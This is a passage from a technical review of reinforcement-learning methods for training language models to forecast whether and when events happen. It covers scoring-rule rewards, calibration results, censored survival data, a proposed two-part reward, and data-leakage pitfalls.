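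In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much this noise matters. Levy took maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Levy rewarded one model for matching the answer itself. For a second model, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100. The second model did nearly as well as the first in one run, but in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

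Levy then trained on market prices instead of outcomes, since a price of 30 cents carries more information than a "no". After training on 512 Polymarket markets, a small model came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that the model learned to imitate traders, but not whether it predicted events any better. Prices are attractive for teaching dates because a deadline ladder supplies targets for every deadline at once, without waiting for the distant ones to pass. But traders seem to know little about dates, so a model that copied them would share that weakness.

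### Keeping the future hidden

Even when later articles are left out of the prompt, a model can still recall an outcome it read about during its original training, and the reward will then strengthen recall instead of forecasting. In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) told models that it was about a year before a corporate takeover became public, and asked which firms the buyer would want to acquire. The deals were hard to foresee, so a model that named the real target had probably remembered it. Merchant and Levy reduced this recall by amplifying a pattern of internal activity linked to awareness of dates, while keeping at least 90% of the model's performance on two general tests. However, the technique didn't reliably change the models' answers to prediction-market questions, which are closer to the questions researchers train on.

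Using only events from after the model's own data ends is safer, but it limits the horizons the model can learn from. If the data ended eighteen months ago, questions about those events can cover at most eighteen months, so the model can't yet learn from ten-year forecasts this way.

Researchers also have to choose questions by deadline. If they train on every question that has resolved, the surprisingly-early bias will lead the model to overestimate how likely events are.

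### A source of overconfidence in the training method

Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that every question has a similar influence. With probability forecasts, this can make the model overconfident even if the reward is a proper score.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers cluster around 80%. If the event happens, the answers get similar rewards because all of them were nearly right. If it doesn't, the same differences between answers change the reward about four times as much. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes this difference, so "yes" outcomes count four times too heavily relative to "no" outcomes. Training then moves the model from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) towards 94% (odds of 16 to 1).

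Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the general rule for questions with any number of possible outcomes. If q is the true probability of an outcome and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, training pushes the model towards a probability proportional to q / σ. This can make forecasts too sharp, too flat or tilted towards one outcome. In their experiments, forecasts were too sharp. Models trained with the division got worse Brier and log scores than models trained without it, but were about as accurate.

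### Five scoring rules as rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison of rewards so far in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 questions, changing only the reward between runs. They left out the division by the standard deviation. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and had horizons of 7 to 90 days. One asked whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model saw news up to January 15 for that question, and the answer came from later news.

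Two of the rewards were the log and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, divides the forecast probability of the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast, so that exaggeration isn't rewarded. A forecaster who believes 90% scores 0.906 on average by reporting 90% and 0.900 by reporting 100%. The other two, the beta scores, concentrate the penalty on a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

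All five scoring rules are strictly proper, so a perfect learner would end up with the same forecasts under any of them. But a real learner has limited, noisy data, so it matters that the rules penalize different mistakes most heavily. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 5% to 10% would have improved the log score about seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, but the Brier score only about twice as much.

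Turtel and colleagues tested each model on 965 new questions and collected five answers to each. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The ranking column shows the chance that a model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
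| None (untrained) | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every reward improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's score was 9% lower than that, and the best trained model's was 19% lower. Calibration improved much more than ranking. With the log reward, calibration error fell from 11 points to about 4, while the ranking figure rose by less than 0.02.

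Training seems mainly to have lowered probabilities that were too high. Turtel and colleagues estimate how much of each gain came from removing bias, using more relevant information and making answers less erratic. With the log reward, these reduced the untrained model's Brier score by 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%. With the Brier reward, the reductions were 5.8%, 3.7% and 0.4%, so removing bias accounts for more than half of the gain in both cases. Lowering the untrained model's probabilities with a fixed formula might achieve some of that gain without any training, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

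The ranking of the rewards is less certain than the benefit of training. The main comparison used one training run per reward, and chance affects each run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log reward had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and ranking was identical. Calibration error averaged 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, but the worst log run (0.063) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059). The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, from 363 tokens on average with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so they didn't all use the same amount of computing. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

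The greatest weakness for confidence about when is that each question has only one deadline and the paper doesn't break down results by time to deadline. Errors at near and distant deadlines may therefore cancel out in the overall calibration error. This would be easy to check by splitting the questions into three groups of about 320 by time to deadline. The chance error in each group's average would be roughly 2.5 points, small enough to reveal a gap of 10 points.

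Rewards based on a single deadline also don't show whether a model learned that events in news stories often never happen or that they usually take longer than the stories suggest, because a model gets the same reward for either lesson on a 60-day question.

The same method has also worked outside the news, on hospital records, where notes written later in a patient's stay supplied the outcomes. Training on 6,900 questions from 702 admissions cut a model's calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040 and its Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145. Dated records like these are useful because both the questions and their answers can be drawn from them.

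### Several forecasts of the same event

Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet system comes closer to teaching a model about time. The model forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known, and each forecast receives its own reward. On each date, the model searches an archive of news published up to then and gives a probability for every possible outcome. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 3,965 tasks drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events, all of which came after the model's release.

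The test covered 230 events from March to May 2026. Its Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so the figures are higher than those of Turtel and colleagues and can't be compared with them. Training with one date per event cut the score from 0.731 to 0.668. Training with several dates cut it to 0.626, close to the 0.624 scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model.

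| Time before the outcome | Brier improvement from training on several dates instead of one |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

This is one of the few training results broken down by horizon, and the gain is largest for the earliest forecasts. A Brier score can also improve when a model gets better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so this result doesn't test calibration at each horizon. The early forecasts may also have had more room to improve. Both versions of the training used the same number of updates, but one had nearly four times as many distinct tasks. Its advantage may come from that variety and have little to do with seeing the same event at different times.

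Still, the design rewards a model for lowering its forecast as the deadline approaches and nothing happens, a skill it couldn't learn from a single date. A model that keeps its forecast unchanged will lose points on the later dates. Ye and colleagues don't report whether the trained model lowers its forecasts by the right amount, and it may change them only when there is news.

Most of the improvement came from using evidence better. Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had each model forecast from both sets. Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved a given model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The score was slightly worse, at 0.630, when the model could carry notes from one date to the next. This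 may be because each date has its own reward, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

### Rewards for a whole distribution

Forecasting a date requires a probability distribution over possible dates, and a reward that scores a single probability can't train a model to produce one. Two groups have instead used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution with the outcome, as a reward, though they get the distribution from different sources.

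Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, let the model give a single number each time and treat repeated answers to the same question as the distribution. The reward for the whole set is

− (average distance from the true value) + ½ × (average distance between answers)

where the second average pairs every answer with every answer, including itself. The first term draws the answers towards the truth and the second stops them from bunching together. To give credit to one answer, the program removes it and recalculates the reward for the set. The answer's credit is the amount by which the set was better with it.

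In an example from the paper, the answers are 3, 4 and 8 and the true value is 5. These numbers could be years until a ban. Together, the three answers score −0.89.

| Answer | Reward based on squared error | Score of the set without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | +0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | +0.36 |

Squared error penalizes the answer 8 most, although it is the only answer above the true value. The new reward gives 8 the same score as 4. It gives 3 a lower score than either, because 4 is also below the true value and is closer to it. A model rewarded for low squared error does best by giving its expected value every time, so its answers stop reflecting its uncertainty.

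Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict how fast a program runs, how much memory it needs and several properties of molecules, and trained a smaller model on artificial data. They then built ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the same correction to the width of every method's ranges, the share containing the true value differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 with ordinary training on correct answers and 42 with the squared-error reward. The squared-error ranges must therefore have contained the true value only about half of the time.

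The new reward didn't reduce accuracy. On program speed, the correlation between the predicted and true order was 0.66 with the new reward, 0.61 with ordinary training and 0.60 with squared error. Park and colleagues also added a bonus for varied answers to the squared-error reward, but this didn't produce the same benefit, and the correlation was 0.59.

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask for the distribution in a single answer. The model predicts how fast a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, will run compared with a reference version. It gives a probability for each of eight speed ranges, from much slower to much faster. Because each answer contains a distribution, each gets its own CRPS. Khan and colleagues add this score to a reward of 1 for naming the right range as the most likely. They also tried the Brier score in place of the CRPS.

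| Where the answer puts all its probability | Right range named | 1 − Brier score | 1 − CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The next range | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Four ranges away | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The CRPS did not work better for ordered ranges, even though it gives partial credit for a near miss. The last column of the next table shows how close a search gets to the fastest kernel available if it tests only the kernels the model ranks highest.

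| Training of GPT-OSS-20B | Calibration error | Speed recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 82.9% |
| Right range only | 0.410 | 81.6% |
| Right range and CRPS | 0.416 | 81.8% |
| Right range and Brier | 0.335 | 84.9% |

Adding the CRPS changed almost nothing compared with rewarding the correct range alone. The sizes of the rewards may explain this. Moving an answer from a neighbouring range to the correct one earns 1 for the exact match and only 0.14 from the CRPS, so the CRPS has little influence on what the model learns. The measure of calibration also favours the Brier score, because it checks only how often the most likely range is exactly right. All three kinds of training increased the average distance between predicted and actual speed, a measure that takes near misses into account, but the CRPS version increased it least. The experiment suggests caution in combining rewards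 of different sizes, and is only weak evidence against the CRPS itself.

### From numbers to dates

The time until an event can be given as a number of days, so Park and colleagues' method could train a model to give dates whose spread matches its uncertainty. But a user would have to ask many times to see that spread (Park and colleagues sample 32 answers in their tests). Khan and colleagues' format would give the user the whole distribution in one reply.

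Neither method has a place for events that don't happen. A molecule always has a solubility to predict, but a city may never ban gas stoves, and there is no way to measure the distance between "never" and year five. Khan and colleagues faced a similar problem because some kernels fail to run or give wrong results, and they left those kernels out of the training data. Their model therefore learns how fast a kernel is if it works, much as a timing distribution gives the date of an event if it happens, but it doesn't learn whether the kernel works.

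Researchers may also have to wait years to find out when an event such as a ban happens, whereas they can measure a program's speed today by running it. Leaving out events that haven't happened yet would teach the model that events come sooner than they do. No one seems to have used a CRPS reward to train a language model on the dates of real events, so the gains from these numerical tasks are only a reason to try it.

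### Learning from patients' event times

Medical datasets do record when events happened, and they include many patients whose event hadn't happened when observation stopped. Two groups have trained language models on such data, and they handle this censoring differently.

Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, use a Cox model to handle censoring. They fit it in the usual way to patients' records, including those of censored patients, and calculate each patient's risk of having the event by a fixed time. They then describe each patient in words and train a small language model to complete the line "Risk:" with the Cox model's figure, such as 0.2374. The language model is given no event times and learns only to reproduce these probabilities.

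The language model came close to the Cox model on new patients. In data on people who had had a heart attack, its concordance index was 0.756, against 0.766 for the Cox model, and its calibration error was 0.071, against 0.058. Kuo and colleagues derive this error from the slope between predicted and observed risk, so it isn't comparable with the 0.043 of Turtel and colleagues. The language model did less well at preserving its teacher's ordering of patients, especially for patients who had the event.

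This method does train calibrated probabilities, but the Cox model limits how accurate they can be. If the Cox model wrongly assumes constant hazard ratios, the student will learn the same error. Comparing the student with its teacher also doesn't show how much better it is than a language model without this training. The student gives a risk for only one horizon, but a Cox model can supply the risk at any time within the study, so the same approach could teach several horizons.

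In *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the model descriptions of two patients and ask which will have the event first, instead of asking for probabilities. In their example, patient A has the event after 5 years, B has it after 10, and C leaves the study after 8 years without it. The question "Will it happen within nine years?" would have no known answer for C, so the researcher would have to drop the case. C can still be compared with A, because C had not had the event when A did. Only the pair of B and C is unusable.

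Few patients in medical studies have the event, so training on pairs that include a censored patient preserves a lot of data. In a study of bone fractures, 96% of the training pairs included a censored patient. To score a new patient, the model compares them with 50 people from the training data. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model predicts that the new patient will have the event first.

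For deaths in intensive care, the better of two language models had a concordance index of 0.784, compared with 0.753 for a Cox model and 0.770 for the best of three neural networks. For fractures, the language models scored about 0.74, almost the same as the Cox model. The uncertainty intervals overlap in both cases, so any advantage is modest.

Wei and colleagues train models only to rank patients, and they report only measures of ranking. A score of 80% means that the patient ranks above 40 of the 50 people in the comparison group, not that the event has an 80% chance of happening, and it comes without a date. The comparison also merges whether with when, because a patient can rank low either by having the event late or by never having it. To get probabilities, a researcher would have to add a step, such as checking what share of past cases with a similar score had the event by each deadline.

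## How could a model be trained to report the two separately?

The most direct way to get two separate answers from a model is to ask for both and reward each one. Researchers have tested most parts of this design on other tasks, but nobody seems to have combined them for real events.

### What the model would report

For the question about gas stoves, the model would read news published before a cutoff date, reason in writing and then give π, its probability of a ban by a stated last date, such as the end of 2036. It would also give ten percentages that add up to 100 and divide the timing probability among the ten years. A's answer would be 90%, followed by 10% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and so on. Each question would come with a last date and intervals. These should vary between questions, with weeks for a ceasefire and years for a building code, so that the model learns to take them into account.

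| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a probability with a proper score once the outcome is known | Tested on news events with one deadline |
| Forecasting the same event on several dates | Tested on prediction-market events |
| Giving probabilities for ordered intervals in one answer | Tested on the speed of computer programs |
| Learning from cases where only a minimum time is known | Tested on the running time of programs, without written reasoning |
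| Reporting π and a timing distribution for real events, with a reward for each | Proposal |

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an existing reward for a model that gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The model earns a point if the answer is correct and loses the Brier score of its confidence. A model trained this way might reply "2028, with 40% confidence", which doesn't show how the other 60% is distributed. The eight probabilities that Khan and colleagues asked for would show this, but their model had no π to report. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train on resolved news events, but it uses only yes-or-no outcomes and leaves richer ones to future work.

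### The reward

The proposed reward is

W + λT

where W is the log score for whether the event happens, T is the log score for when, and λ is a positive number that sets how much timing counts. T is zero if the event doesn't happen.

Honest reporting is the best policy for any positive λ. Suppose the model believes that the event has probability π\* and that, if it happens, interval j has probability g\*ⱼ. The model reports π and gⱼ. Its expected reward is

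π\* log π + (1 − π\*) log(1 − π) + λπ\* × Σ g\*ⱼ log gⱼ

The first two terms contain only the reported π and form the expected log score for a yes-or-no question, which is highest when π equals π\*. The sum at the end contains only the reported timing distribution, and it is highest when every gⱼ equals g\*ⱼ. The factor in front of it, λπ\*, doesn't depend on what the model reports, so it changes how much a timing error lowers the score but not which timing report scores best. For example, a model that believes 90% and reports 80% loses about 0.05 bits on average, whatever λ is and whatever dates it gives.

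This is a special case of a theorem by Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*. They consider forecasters who care about only some of the possible outcomes, here the dates up to the last one. They prove that if you add a strictly proper score for the distribution within those outcomes to a strictly proper score for the chance that one of them occurs, only a truthful report gets the best expected score. A designer could therefore score dates with the CRPS, which gives credit for near misses, and keep the log score for π.

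Both parts are necessary. A score for the conditional distribution does not depend on the predicted probability of the event, as *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) points out, so T alone would leave π untrained. If the score were instead the log of the probability given to the actual year, and zero if no ban came, the model would do best by always reporting a π of 100%, because it would lose nothing when there was no ban. Holzmann and Klar explain that an early rule of this type favours forecasts with too much probability on the outcomes of interest.

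The program could keep the log score finite by rejecting any answer that gives less than 0.5% to an interval, to "ban" or to "no ban". With λ = 1, the worst valid answer would then score about −15.3 bits, so an unreadable answer should score lower, perhaps −16. Khan and colleagues gave unreadable answers zero, which was the lowest reward in their system but would be the highest possible here.

### One training step

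Suppose the ban comes in year two, and the model has given four answers. All four have π = 90%, but they put different shares of the timing probability in year two. The table uses λ = 1.

| Timing probability in year two | W | T | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.15 | −5.64 | −5.80 | −2.28 |
| 10% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −3.47 | +0.04 |
| 15% | −0.15 | −2.74 | −2.89 | +0.62 |
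| 30% | −0.15 | −1.74 | −1.89 | +1.62 |

Training then makes the reasoning behind the 30% answer more likely and the reasoning behind the 2% answer much less likely. The 30% may still have been too high, but over many questions the model gets the most reward by reporting its honest estimate. If the only question had been "within ten years?", all four answers would have received the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from them.

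If the ban doesn't come, the model also learns nothing from these four answers, because each would get −3.32 for W and zero for T. It would then learn only from answers with different values of π, and only about whether the ban will come.

When answers differ in both π and the dates, a single reward can give credit to the wrong part. An answer with the best π and the worst dates might score below average, and training would discourage both. Such errors cancel out over many answers, but they slow learning. One remedy is to have the model state π before the dates. The dates then can't affect W, so the program could judge the words that give the dates by T alone. This would remove some noise without changing what the model learns in the long run, though nobody seems to have tried it on forecasts.

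Dividing by the standard deviation can make forecasts overconfident, so the step leaves it out. Turtel and colleagues also dropped a common penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, a model has to balance accuracy against staying close to its old forecasts, so honest reporting may no longer earn the highest reward.

### The alternative of scoring every deadline

A simpler design would have the model give the cumulative probability at each deadline and add up the Brier scores. Each of those scores is proper, so with enough data the model would learn the right probability for every deadline. Dividing each probability by the last one would then give the timing distribution. In theory, therefore, the model could learn nothing more from W + λT.

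With limited data, the two rewards put different weight on timing. Suppose a model's π is correct, but it puts 70% of the timing probability in the first five years when the correct share is 50%. Suppose also that the ladder has deadlines at five and ten years.

| Chance of a ban within ten years | Average cost of the timing error on the Brier ladder | Average cost with W + λT (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
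| 90% | 0.0324 | 0.113 bits |
| 9% | 0.0003 | 0.011 bits |

The columns have different units, so only the change between rows matters. When the ban is a tenth as likely, the penalty falls to a hundredth on the ladder and to a tenth with W + λT. The ladder therefore does little to train a model on the timing of unlikely events, which is where market prices were worst. However, the error in the second row raises the five-year probability only from 4.5% to 6.3%, and few decisions depend on that difference.

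The rewards also differ when the model is wrong about π. Suppose A's forecast of 90% over ten years and 22.5% over two is right, but the model keeps reporting a π of 60%. The ladder still rewards a two-year probability of 22.5%, so the model would learn to put 37.5% of the timing probability in the first two years instead of the correct 25%. With the split, W + λT, it would learn the correct 25%, but its two-year probability would be only 15%. The ladder is therefore better for someone who needs the two-year probability, while the split makes it easier to find out what the model has got wrong.

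*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how fast models learn from each kind of score. They trained a small language model to predict numbers from an artificial distribution with two peaks, using either the log score or squared errors at a series of thresholds, much like a deadline ladder, with the same number of updates for each.

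| Training score | CRPS on new cases | Squared error against the true distribution (thousandths) | Updates at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.2165 | 3.4 | 750 to 800 |
| Squared error at thresholds | 0.2197 | 5.8 | 1,900 to 2,050 |

Lower is better in the first two columns of figures, so the version trained with the log score did slightly better even on the CRPS, which the threshold version was trained to improve. However, the threshold version was checked at only two of 9,999 thresholds each time it saw a case. With a ladder of ten deadlines, training could check all ten, which would probably narrow the gap. The task also had no equivalent of "never", and the model didn't reason before answering.

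With the log score, though, one surprising date can dominate a training step. In the worked example, the 2% answer moves the model more than any other. Brier scores have an upper limit, so a ladder scored with them is less sensitive to a wrongly recorded date.

The explicit split may therefore be useful mainly because it helps the model learn faster from rare events, shows which part of a forecast is wrong and gives the user two clear answers. An experiment could test these benefits separately, since either form of answer can be trained with either reward. Researchers could train four versions of one model. Two would report π and a timing distribution, and the other two would report a probability at every deadline. In each pair, one version would be trained with W + λT and the other with the Brier ladder. All four would need the same questions and computing budget, and several runs each.

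If W + λT gave better dates for unlikely events without worsening the probabilities at early deadlines, researchers would have a good reason to use it. If only the form of the answer mattered, they could keep the two-part answer and train it with the ladder. If neither mattered, they could ask the model for cumulative probabilities and separate the two parts afterwards by division.

### Getting enough dates

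Only events that happen provide a date to learn from. Turtel and colleagues compared rewards using 7,076 training questions. The events happened in 27% of them, which would give about 1,900 dates. Raising λ gives each date more weight, but it also magnifies the noise from each date and adds no new information.

A better remedy is to add questions about events already known to have happened, such as "If the city bans gas stoves by the end of 2036, when will it do so?" Wang and colleagues test models with questions about the dates of events that did happen. In training, the program would score only T on these questions. Choosing events because they happened would distort W but not T, which already assumes that the event happens. However, the choice of events must not depend on their dates. If sudden bans get more press than slow ones, the model will learn dates that are too early. Too many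 such questions might also teach the model to reason as if every event will happen, so they need to be mixed with ordinary ones.

Training data for distant dates is harder to get. Half of the training forecasts that Ye and colleagues used had horizons of eight days or less, and those in *Future-as-Label* ranged from days to several weeks.

A ten-year question asked two years ago can still provide training data, because its first two years have passed. The safe method is to cut the forecast off at the two-year mark and then score it with W + λT as before.

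Without the cut, the reward is safe only if λ is 1. Suppose the program gives W + λT for bans that have happened and log(1 − πG) for cities with no ban yet. If λ is above 1, the model could gain by lowering π and moving more of the timing probability into the first two years, which can leave its two-year forecast unchanged. If λ is below 1, the model could gain by raising π to 100%.

Yan and colleagues show that incomplete cases are worth keeping. They trained a model to predict how long programs take to run and stopped 45% of the training programs early, so the model learned only that these took longer than a certain time. Using those cases reduced the CRPS by 7% compared with discarding them. The Brier score for whether a program would exceed a fixed time limit improved from 0.155 to 0.128. But incomplete cases can't show when distant events happen.

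Simulated worlds can supply distant outcomes immediately. Lee and colleagues also suggest running the same game many times from one starting point with different random events, which would give a target close to the true probability. If a city fell in 60 of 100 runs, and 15 of those 60 falls came in the first interval, the targets would be about 60% for π and 25% for the first interval. Averaging W and T over all 100 runs would remove most of the luck from each reward.

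The drawback is that the skill may not transfer to real events. Lee and colleagues warn that their game is simplified, with fixed rules and scripted opponents. A model could learn how quickly wars develop in the game and apply that pace to real ones. The existing questions also cover the state of the game on a given turn, so researchers would have to write new ones about when something first happens. Lee and colleagues propose adding other simulators, including models of epidemics. Training on several might teach general habits, such as widening a date range when little is known.

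### Old events and the model's memory

Many past events have known ten-year outcomes, but a model may remember them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested telling models to ignore everything they knew after a certain date. The models still did better on events from before their training data ended, even when their written reasoning seemed to use nothing from after that date. Checking the reasoning for forbidden facts will therefore miss some cases where a model uses what it remembers.

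Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how much models remember about 675 late-stage cancer trials. Given only a description of each trial's design, without its title, four models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. When a completed trial was compared with one that had stopped early, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the completed trial higher 90% of the time. The figure was 72% on 136 trials that ended in or after December 2025. Some of the drop may come from differences between the trials, but a reward based on the older trials would clearly reinforce a lot of recall.

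The records can also leak the answer. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who had actually joined. Ranking trials by the ratio of actual to planned patients was correct 76% of the time, without any model. Using each record as it stood on the forecast date avoids this problem, but that is possible only where someone has kept the old versions.

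Models' imprecise memory for dates offers little protection. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) describes a model that correctly recalled Anna Sawai's Emmy award but misdated the ceremony by a week. A week's error hardly affects questions about years, which are the questions that most need old events.

Researchers could hide from the model which event a question is about, as Wang and colleagues did by changing names and shifting dates. This also hides useful information. A model that doesn't know which state a city is in can't use what it knows about that state's politics, and moving a December vote to June can break its link with an election.

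A stricter remedy is to train a new model only on text from before a historical cutoff. A model whose data ended in 2006 could forecast the following decade without having read about it, and developers could then train it on the real ten-year outcomes. But it would have much less text to learn from, and it might reason too poorly for the results to apply to current systems. Starting with a small model would reduce the memory problem but wouldn't fix the poor reasoning. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), larger models remember more about the world and so are more likely to leak outcomes.

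A model's published cutoff date is only a rough guide to which events came after its training data ended. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It said it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They admit that it may have guessed, because people were already discussing the visit in October. Using only events after a model's release avoids this doubt but leaves out some recent outcomes.

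Search tools can also leak information about the future. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US elections, although the date became important only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Such leaks matter more in training than in a test, because a model rewarded for exploiting them will learn to look for them. A fixed archive of dated news articles is safer but gives the model fewer sources.

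The order of training questions can also give away answers. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries that came before it. Sorting the questions by date helps, but a model that has just learned what happened last month still gets no practice at forecasting years ahead. A clean test of ten-year forecasts made in 2016 would need training questions that had all resolved by 2016, so the ten-year questions among them would have to date from 2006 or earlier.

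### Questions that give away the answer

Researchers often use a language model to turn news articles into questions because this is cheap. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for instance, generates up to three questions from each article. But the news mostly reports things that happened. A model trained on questions about those reports would learn to overestimate how likely events are, so its values of π would be too high.

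A question's wording can also reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues quote a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless a body had been found there. On one set of news-based questions, simple classifiers that did no real forecasting were right more than 80% of the time.

The best remedy is to write the questions before anyone knows the answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wrote questions this way in autumn 2025 and checked the outcomes the following January. About 29% of the events happened, close to the 30% typical of questions on Metaculus. Only 1,499 of 14,073 draft questions passed the checks, and an automated system got about 5% of the answers wrong. The method also requires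 waiting for the outcomes, which took months here and would take ten years for a ten-year question.

For past events, researchers can show the question writer only articles from before the cutoff, as *Future-as-Label* does. This avoids waiting for events to resolve, but if the writer is a language model whose training data covers what happened next, its choice of questions may still reflect the outcome. Filtering out bad questions afterwards can leave few usable ones. *FutureSim* (2026) started with more than 10,000 news articles and kept 330 questions.

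Training on timing needs an accurate date as well as a correct yes or no. *Future-as-Label* uses the date of the earliest source that supports the outcome, which may be later than the event itself. Fan and colleagues searched for each date at least twice and dropped events whose dates disagreed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market. This left 208 of 256 events. Yearly intervals would allow a much looser limit than six hours, but an error around New Year could still put an event in the wrong year.

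### Stock date ranges

A model could learn to give nearly the same percentages for every event of one type, such as 10% a year for any new regulation. If those percentages match the average for that type, the model will get a reasonable T score and may pass a calibration test. W + λT rewards a model for doing better than this, but training can use that reward only if the sampled answers differ. If all the answers to a question contain the same ten percentages, their T scores are equal and the model learns nothing more about the date.

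Sampling with more randomness would produce more variety, but also more unreadable answers. Another option is to use the reward that Park and colleagues designed for sets of single-number answers. But if each answer is already a full distribution, rewarding only the set would allow every answer to be too narrow as long as their average was right. A user who asks once would then get a badly calibrated forecast.

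Paired questions seem more promising. For example, two cities might be alike except that one has scheduled a vote for the spring, so a model that gave the same stock answer for both would do badly on at least one. Real pairs are hard to find, and invented ones have no outcome to score. A simulator can create pairs by changing one fact and running the game again, but it is again doubtful whether the training would transfer to real questions.

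### Testing the trained model

The test should use new questions, written before the outcomes are known, with a series of deadlines for each event. The number of questions needed depends mainly on T. Suppose the difference in T between two models typically varies by about one bit from event to event. An average over 400 events would then have a standard error of 0.05 bits, small enough to detect a gain of about 0.1 bits. Only events that happen have dates, so if 28% of them happen, getting 400 dates requires about 1,400 questions.

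Those questions should cover many unrelated subjects. Fan and colleagues' 338 deadline ladders came from only 45 storylines, and one surprise in a conflict can decide many ladders at once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit correlated questions by assuming one election result and basing all its other forecasts on it, which would earn it an excellent score half of the time.

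Researchers should leave some horizons out of the training data. For example, they could train on deadlines up to six months away, except those between two and three months, then test the model on the excluded range and on deadlines a year away. Good results on the excluded range would show that the model can interpolate between horizons it was trained on. The one-year results would better indicate how far to trust it on distant dates, where training data will always be scarce.

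The results should show W and T separately for each horizon. W should be compared with the frequency of similar events, and T with a forecast that assumes a constant daily chance. Both should also be compared with the untrained model's answers in the same format, because asking for two numbers may help without any training. Another baseline is a model trained on single deadlines. If its T is just as good, the extra reward for dates has not improved T.

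Two further checks are easy to run. Researchers can ask for the probability of the same event by March, June and December in separate conversations and compare the answers with π × G from the two-part report. Large gaps would mean that the model has learned to produce the two-part report without changing its other forecasts. They can also swap the timing distributions between events of the same type with the same intervals, then recalculate T. If T hardly changes, the model is giving stock dates that aren't specific to each event.

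The last check is whether the model's prose matches its numbers. W + λT rewards only the numbers, so a model could report a median date of 2034 and still write that a ban is "coming soon". Asking readers to estimate the chances from the prose alone would reveal the mismatch. A language model could replace these readers during training, when thousands of answers need checking, but the final test needs human readers.
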